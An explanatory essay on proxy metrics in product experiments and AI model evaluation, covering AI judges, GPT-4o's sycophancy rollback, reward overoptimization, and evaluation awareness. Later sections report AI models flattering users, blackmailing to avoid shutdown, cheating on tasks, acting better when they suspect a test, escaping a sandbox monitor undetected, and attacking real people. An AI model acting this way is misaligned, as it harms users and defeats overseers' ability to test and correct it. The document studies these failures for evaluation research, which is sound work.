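1. **Shrink the estimate.** Most past changes had effects smaller than 3 points, so part of this one is probably luck. The share to keep is 2²/(2² + 1.5²) = 0.64, which gives a best estimate of 0.64 × 3 = 1.92 points.
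2. **Convert it to learning.** Each point on the proxy predicts 0.5 × 0.02/2 = 0.005 SD on the test, so the expected gain is 1.92 × 0.005 = 0.0096 SD.
3. **Allow for what the proxy misses.** By the earlier formula, the proxy's quality is 0.5/√(1 + 1.5²/2²) = 0.4. The remaining uncertainty about learning has an SD of 0.02 × √(1 − 0.4²) = 0.0183. The chance that learning rose is Φ(0.0096/0.0183), or about 70%.

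The calculation assumes that true effects are roughly normally distributed with a mean of zero. If the company's past changes usually helped students learn, the chance would be higher.

The result depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation of true effects | Expected learning gain (SD) | Chance that learning rose |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.0058 | 38% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.0038 | 58% |
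| 0.5 | 0.0096 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 0.0154 | 84% |
| 1 | 0.0192 | 95% |

The chance that the proxy rose is the same in every row. A larger experiment would help only a little. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that learning rose would be 81% even if the company knew that the proxy had risen by exactly 3 points. For that chance to reach 95% with the original standard error, the measured rise would have to be about 9.4 points. Almost no change would produce a measured rise that large, since measured effects have an SD of only 2.5 points.

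The company may still be right to launch the change, since the expected effect is positive, especially if the change is easy to reverse.

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, turns this kind of calculation into a rule. A company launches a change if the risk of harming the outcome is low enough, drops it if the chance of a benefit is too low, and runs a live experiment otherwise. The company has to estimate the correlation and the SDs, which adds error. In his simulations, companies aimed to keep harmful changes to at most 5% of launches. 20% of the companies exceeded that limit when they had 100 past experiments to learn from, and 6% did when they had 400. Few tutoring companies have even 100 experiments with a delayed test.

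### Checking AI judges against real outcomes

Schultzberg developed the rule for scores from AI judges, which are language models that grade another model's replies. Developers can use these judges to test a change before any student sees it. They usually check a judge by comparing its grades with human ones, as Khan Academy did for cognitive engagement. But to decide on a launch, they need to know whether changes that raise the judge's scores also improve users' outcomes.

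In one encouraging case, *A/B Agent* (2026) used a language model to score strategies for online experiments, and its overall scores correlated at 0.67 with live test results. The system that generated the strategies could use only information from before each test, so it could not copy the result.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a large digital bank, uses AI judges to develop its support agents. It reports a strong correlation between the judges' scores and live results. Customer satisfaction rose for all five agents tested live. But Nubank tests a version on customers only if the judges score it well. The live results therefore show that the process finds good versions, but not whether the rejected versions would have done worse.

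In a follow-up, *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) had Nubank's agents talk to simulated customers. Across four versions of one agent, judges' scores for simulated conversations closely followed their scores for real ones. With only four versions, a correlation of at least 0.8 would appear about 10% of the time even if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Both sets also came from judges, so the comparison doesn't show that either predicts satisfaction.

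The live test that followed is stronger evidence. The team screened 29 configurations with simulated customers and chose a new model. In the live test, this model raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a human by 8.8 percentage points, but satisfaction did not change significantly. A team that wanted to improve satisfaction would need a different check.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports much weaker results. An AI judge looked at screenshots of two versions of a web page and predicted which had won a real experiment. The paper comes from Squoosh, a company that sells such predictions. Across 330 experiments, the judge's agreement with the results was 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.25). For experiments with a statistically significant winner, agreement was 0.11, with a confidence interval that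 included zero.

The judge seemed to do better when its repeated votes mostly agreed, so Squoosh tested the judge's unanimous predictions on new experiments. Of 33 such predictions, 76% were right, whereas always picking the new version would have been right 94% of the time. The sample is too small to show that unanimous predictions are useless, but it gives no support for relying on them. On 31 experiments that the judge had also called unanimously in an earlier run, it gave the same answer every time, so its consistency was no sign of accuracy.

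Schultzberg found a similarly weak relationship in 183 headline experiments from the news site Upworthy. After correction for noise, an AI judge's ratings explained about 2% of the variation in effects on clicks. His rule would have launched a headline without a live experiment only if its rating rose by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so it sent every headline to a live experiment. But the judge rated how informative the headlines were, and a headline can get clicks by withholding information. The result illustrates a mismatch between proxy and outcome, and it provides little evidence about how well a judge designed to predict clicks would work.

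A judge can also be biased toward one version's style. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a new version gives 2 percentage points more good replies, but the judge is 3 points less likely to rate a good reply as good when it is in the new style. The new version then scores 0.25 points lower than the old one. Grading more replies makes this estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

To find such a bias, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes collecting better labels for a small sample from each version. The method learns how a cheap judge's scores relate to an expensive measure, much as a surrogate index relates short-term results to later ones. It then checks whether the predictions are still right on average for each new version. In a test with nearly 5,000 prompts and five versions of an AI system, it ordered pairs of versions correctly 99% of the time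 with expensive labels for 5% of the data. The check also detected that the predictions for a deliberately unhelpful version were much too high.

However, the expensive measure was a score from GPT-5, a stronger AI model, so the test shows that a cheap judge can stand in for a better one. A tutoring company would need to use a delayed test as the expensive measure, which could be much harder to predict from a conversation. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) found that AI judges were unreliable even at predicting whether users were satisfied with personalized research tools, and giving the judges more examples didn't help.

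*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users change what they write when the model changes, as Khanmigo's users did when answers became harder to get. A comparison on stored prompts may therefore rank two models differently than a live experiment would.

Experiments with simulated users don't rely on stored prompts, but they require other assumptions. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) conclude in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* that an experiment on AI-simulated responses is "correct only by assumption", and that the assumptions are hardest to defend where such experiments would be most useful. A company that has tested many similar changes on students can check its simulations against those results, but it also has the least need for simulations.

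### When past experiments stop being a guide

All these methods assume that the next change resembles the earlier ones, so experiments on hints are a poor guide to a new reward system or a new model.

Combining different kinds of changes can make the problem worse. Suppose changes to hints tend to raise both the proxy and learning, while changes to rewards tend to lower both. A plot of all the changes will slope upward even if, among the changes to hints alone, a larger rise in the proxy doesn't predict a larger gain in learning. In Schultzberg's example, the proxy appears to explain 81% of the variation in outcomes, but none of it within either group.

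He also simulated a company that pooled past data on prompt changes, for which the proxy was good, and model changes, for which it was nearly worthless. A rule based on the pooled data was meant to keep harmful launches to at most 5%, but 10.6% of the model changes launched were harmful. A rule based only on past model changes would have required a live experiment for every model change.

The relationship can also break down because a team tries hard to raise the proxy. In the worked example, past changes came from people trying to improve the tutor in ordinary ways. If the team generates hundreds of prompts and keeps those with the highest scores, it will increasingly select prompts that raise the score without teaching more, such as ones that lead struggling students to skip the next item. Shrinking the estimate corrects for luck but not for this problem, because few of the past changes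 raised the score without teaching more.

A company may not notice this problem if it launches the changes with the highest proxy scores without measuring their effect on the outcome. It runs live experiments only on the uncertain changes, and the problem is among the high-scoring ones. Schultzberg simulated a case in which improvements beyond a certain size began to lower the outcome. The share of harmful launches rose to 31%, although the launch rule was meant to limit it to 10%. Monitoring the live experiments on uncertain changes detected the problem in only 1.7% of the simulations. When the company also ran live experiments on a random 40% of the changes it was launching, it detected the problem in 96%, typically within three or four rounds of launches.

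A tutoring company could check a random sample of its launches the same way, using a delayed test. The sample has to include the changes that look best on the proxy, even though the team will see the least reason to test them.

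## Model updates judged by intermediate measures: GPT-4o and Claude

In April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, because users in a live experiment seemed to like it. Four days later, the company started withdrawing the update because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI had judged the update much as Khan Academy judges changes to Khanmigo, with stored tests followed by a live comparison. Unlike Khan Academy, it had also used one of its measures to train the model.

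### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates a model. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good responses, then uses reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes responses, OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include measures of whether responses are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

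The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer responses that agree with them.

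| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stored tests | Math, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some said it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about tone and style |
| Live experiment with a small share of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |
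| Test for sycophancy | – | Not part of the launch process |

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the expert testers named it as the problem. The company gave more weight to the good results on everything it had measured than to the testers' unease, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The consequences could be serious. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

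The surrogate in this decision was users' short-term approval, as shown by their ratings, preferences and usage. The target outcome was whether ChatGPT helps people. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes this as helping them explore ideas, make decisions or envision possibilities. The decision lacked a measure of how often the model agreed with someone it should have contradicted. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

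A larger experiment with the same measures would not have revealed the harm. Suppose that flattery is harmless in 95 of 100 conversations, and in the other five the user is about to make a bad decision. If the new version praises everyone, its ratings may rise even in the five conversations where praise does harm, because people with a bad plan like to hear that it is good.

The experiment was also a poor check on the training because both used the same kind of feedback. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should earn more of them from new users, however it gets them. A tutoring company would make the same mistake if it tuned its tutor to raise next-item correctness and then cited that increase as independent evidence of learning.

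OpenAI tested all the changes together, as Khan Academy could do with its prompts, but it used measures that flattery either improves or does not affect.

### What OpenAI changed afterward

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would block launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, based on proxy measurements or testers' judgment, even if the live experiment looked good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback. In training, it said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target than a thumbs-up, but people can be satisfied for years with an adviser who flatters them.

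It's hard to know how much weight the testers' unease should get. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and its account doesn't include how often testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. If they object to half of all updates, letting them block launches could hold back many good ones. The company could measure how well their unease predicts problems by recording their verdicts before each launch and comparing them with what happens later.

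OpenAI has since built something similar for automated tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that gives a new model the opening parts of real past conversations and counts how often it misbehaves when continuing them. This rate serves as a forecast, which researchers can compare with the rate in actual use after release. The researchers focused on kinds of misbehavior whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation's forecast was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of 11 cases, and more accurate than a forecast from deliberately difficult prompts in 4 of 4. A method with no advantage would do at least that well about 11% and 6% of the time, respectively, so the evidence is encouraging but thin.

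*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, a post about the work, proposes that safety tests should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards", and says that the simulations have already informed deployment decisions. The GPT-4o review lacked this comparison between a proxy and the later result. But the method relies on graders for known kinds of misbehavior, so a problem without a grader will be missing from both the forecast and the scorecard, as sycophancy could have been in April 2025. OpenAI also says that the simulations represent only risks above a certain frequency in current use.

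Models have continued to fail in new ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had not detected. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and improved its monitoring before restoring limited access. By December 2026, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), the company was combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that try to provoke bad behavior. In November, the research group Transluce announced a six-week pilot inside OpenAI to study how well the company's tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behavior.

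### Training a model to raise a score

A score that tracks quality among existing models can stop tracking it once developers train a model to raise the score. The existing chatbots that users rate highly may well be the most helpful, because chatbots may differ more in helpfulness than in flattery. But training a model to raise its ratings favors whatever raises them most easily, so if flattery is easier to learn than giving better advice, the model will learn to flatter.

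Random noise in a score exaggerates the gain from picking the highest-scoring responses, but it doesn't by itself lower their quality. Suppose a score is the sum of a response's quality and unrelated noise, each with an SD of 1, and a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 100 responses. On average, that response's score will be about 3.5 above the mean and its quality about 1.8 above. Quality falls only if the highest scores come from something that makes responses worse, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong.

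Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Developers train a reward model to predict which responses people will prefer, then use its scores to train other models. Asking people to judge responses throughout the experiments would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model's scores instead. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one's judgments, optimized a language model against the smaller ones, and tracked how both the smaller models and the large one scored its responses.

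The smaller reward model's score kept rising. The larger model's score, which represented true quality, rose at first, leveled off and then fell. The researchers fitted one curve for choosing the best of many responses and another for reinforcement learning:

best of many: quality gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: quality gain = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the language model's responses differ from its original ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The values of α and β depend on the reward model and the method.

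If α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the first formula, quality peaks at d = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25, and the gain falls to zero at d = 5. In the second formula, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, whatever the values of α and β. Larger reward models, and those trained on more data, generally allowed more improvement before the decline.

The training score is still rising when quality peaks, so a developer can find the peak only by measuring quality in some other way at several points during training. A company that trains an AI tutor to raise next-item correctness would need to give delayed tests to students taught by each of several intermediate versions. If it tested only the first and last versions, it might find no gain and discard the tutor, even though a version from halfway through training was better.

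These experiments used another model's judgment as the "true" quality, so they don't show how soon people would notice a decline. Rafailov and colleagues later found a similar pattern in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). Quality often declined before training had gone through the data once.

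GPT-4o's sycophancy looks like the same problem, but OpenAI published no such curves. Giving user ratings more weight may have improved the model up to a point, or made its responses worse from the start.

### Training Claude on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Claude's developer, Anthropic, compared training on cases that closely resembled a safety test with training on something quite different. The test puts a model in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by doing something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of test cases.

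The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses in which the AI did nothing wrong. In another version, the responses also reasoned about ethics. The researchers generated these with added instructions about values, which they removed before training. A third dataset contained conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asked the AI for advice, so the AI had no wrongdoing of its own to consider and no actions to take.

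| Training data | Size, in tokens (word fragments) | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI also reasons about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows have almost the same test score, but they differed on a broader automated audit that the researchers had kept separate from training. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior on the audit, and the model trained on advice performed best. A developer with only the test scores would have had no reason to prefer either model, except that the advice dataset was much smaller.

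In Prentice's terms, the score does not capture the whole effect of the training. A 1% rate is better evidence of good behavior if the model learned from advice than if it practiced on near-copies of the test. The researchers point out that training on near-copies also makes remaining problems harder to detect.

Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the artificial dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations very different from its training data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the dilemmas. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models differ in many other ways.

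The advice format alone was not enough. The researchers also had Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and act. When they skipped this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, hardly better than without the additional training. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of this material copied the test. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

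The researchers conclude that explaining why an action is right works better than showing the action alone. The results support this, but the team used the test to compare many versions of its datasets. Choosing training data by the resulting test score is a mild form of optimizing for the test, even if the data look nothing like it. The broader audit is therefore more convincing evidence than the drop to 1%, as long as the team doesn't also use the audit to choose its datasets.

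Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, give another reason not to infer too much from good behavior on training examples. They trained models on different documents about how an AI should behave, then on the same examples. The models could adopt different values depending on which documents they had seen first.

Anthropic had not solved this problem by the end of the year. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, in which one kind of training carried over and another didn't, but it suggests that developers should not expect every attempt to work as well as the one that carried over.

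### From audits to behavior in use

The broader audit is itself a surrogate, because the target outcome is how Claude behaves when people use it. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations their tests don't cover.

Evidence from OpenAI shows that the gap between behavior in tests and in real use can be large. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how AI agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. For all six models, good behavior was less common in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models simply behaved better when watched.

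Telling a model that it was being tested did not significantly change its results. Telling it what the test measured improved them substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a restriction that it would respect in real use.

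These errors can distort comparisons between versions because they don't lower every model's score by the same amount. They depend on how each model interprets the test, so a new version can score better just because it correctly infers the test's purpose.

### When a model suspects a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government, often before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the episodes of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

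This could make a score misleading. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 10% of tempting situations and never suspects a test. A new model also misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, but only 1% of the time when it does. It suspects a test in 96% of test episodes and 2% of real situations.

| | Measured in the test | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 10% |
| New model | 1.4% | 9.8% |

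The test shows a reduction of 86%, while behavior in use has barely changed. AISI's 96% figure doesn't show that this is happening, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it otherwise would. The size of the problem depends on how much the suspicion changes the model's behavior.

Some evidence suggests that telling a model it is being evaluated can change its behavior a lot. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and the author calls the results very tentative.

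Researchers can also weaken a model's internal signals that it is being tested and see what changes. Ivanov quotes an Anthropic report in which suppressing one such signal moderately increased misbehavior. Anthropic examined internal signals during its audits of Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an AI judge linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema argues that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether those choices made the model's behavior look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to adjust the audit's results.

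Training can improve a model's score and also make it more aware of being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4%, while the share of cases in which it mentioned being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. The researchers think greater awareness probably caused part of the improvement. The additional cases in which o3 mentioned a test could explain at most 2.2 points of the 12.6-point drop. Unstated suspicion could explain more, but these figures don't measure it.

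AISI found that, without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take about 6 minutes. If models can work out more without writing it down, a model's not mentioning a test is weaker evidence that it didn't suspect one.

Monitoring models in use could catch what the tests miss, but AISI found that this is getting harder too. In its most weakly protected simulated sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach), a monitor checked the model's actions but not its reasoning. When Mythos 5.2 tried to escape, it succeeded without triggering an alert 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of episodes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all episodes. This was a pre-release version with its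 safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. During a cybersecurity evaluation by AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model says it thought nothing was real.

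Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. The test scores alone can't settle this, since either would improve them.

One remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. In OpenAI's simulations, which start from real conversations, models mentioned being tested about as often as they do in actual use. Developers can also vary what they tell a model about a test, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and report how much the score changes.

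### Where the comparison with tutoring fails

Judging a model by user ratings carries the same basic risk as judging a tutor by whether students answer the next question correctly, but the developer's problem is harder in several ways.

In a tutoring trial, the company changes the tutor and measures the student. Students may copy answers or guess, but nobody adjusts their minds thousands of times to raise next-item correctness. AI developers can adjust a model this way, so a small flaw in the score can affect the model's behavior throughout. The difference would shrink if a company trained its tutor on students' scores, but students would still take the exam without the tutor, so the company would have a result that the tutor can't produce by itself.

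Students also know when they are taking an exam, but this usually does no harm, because an exam is meant to show what they can do when they try. A model that tries to do well on a safety test may not show what it would do when it thinks the situation is real, which is what the test is meant to measure.

The greatest difference between tutoring and AI development is the wait for the target outcome. A tutoring company that trusts the wrong proxy can find out when the exam results arrive, and students usually have time to catch up. Some of the harms AI developers want to prevent are rare and severe, and a developer can't wait for enough of them to occur to check its proxy.

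Anthropic's search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests shows how many transcripts it can take to find rare failures. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access and found three incidents. At that rate, about one in 47,000, a set of 10,000 transcripts would have an 81% chance of containing none. The first search missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. All four incidents happened in tests that were connected to the internet by mistake, so they are weak evidence of the rate in ordinary use.

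Developers therefore have to argue from several kinds of indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior, the company's alignment audits, and safeguards that would limit the damage if a model did misbehave. It also lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than Anthropic believes. If they are, the audits of earlier models would have been misleading too, so several parts of the argument could be wrong for the same reason.
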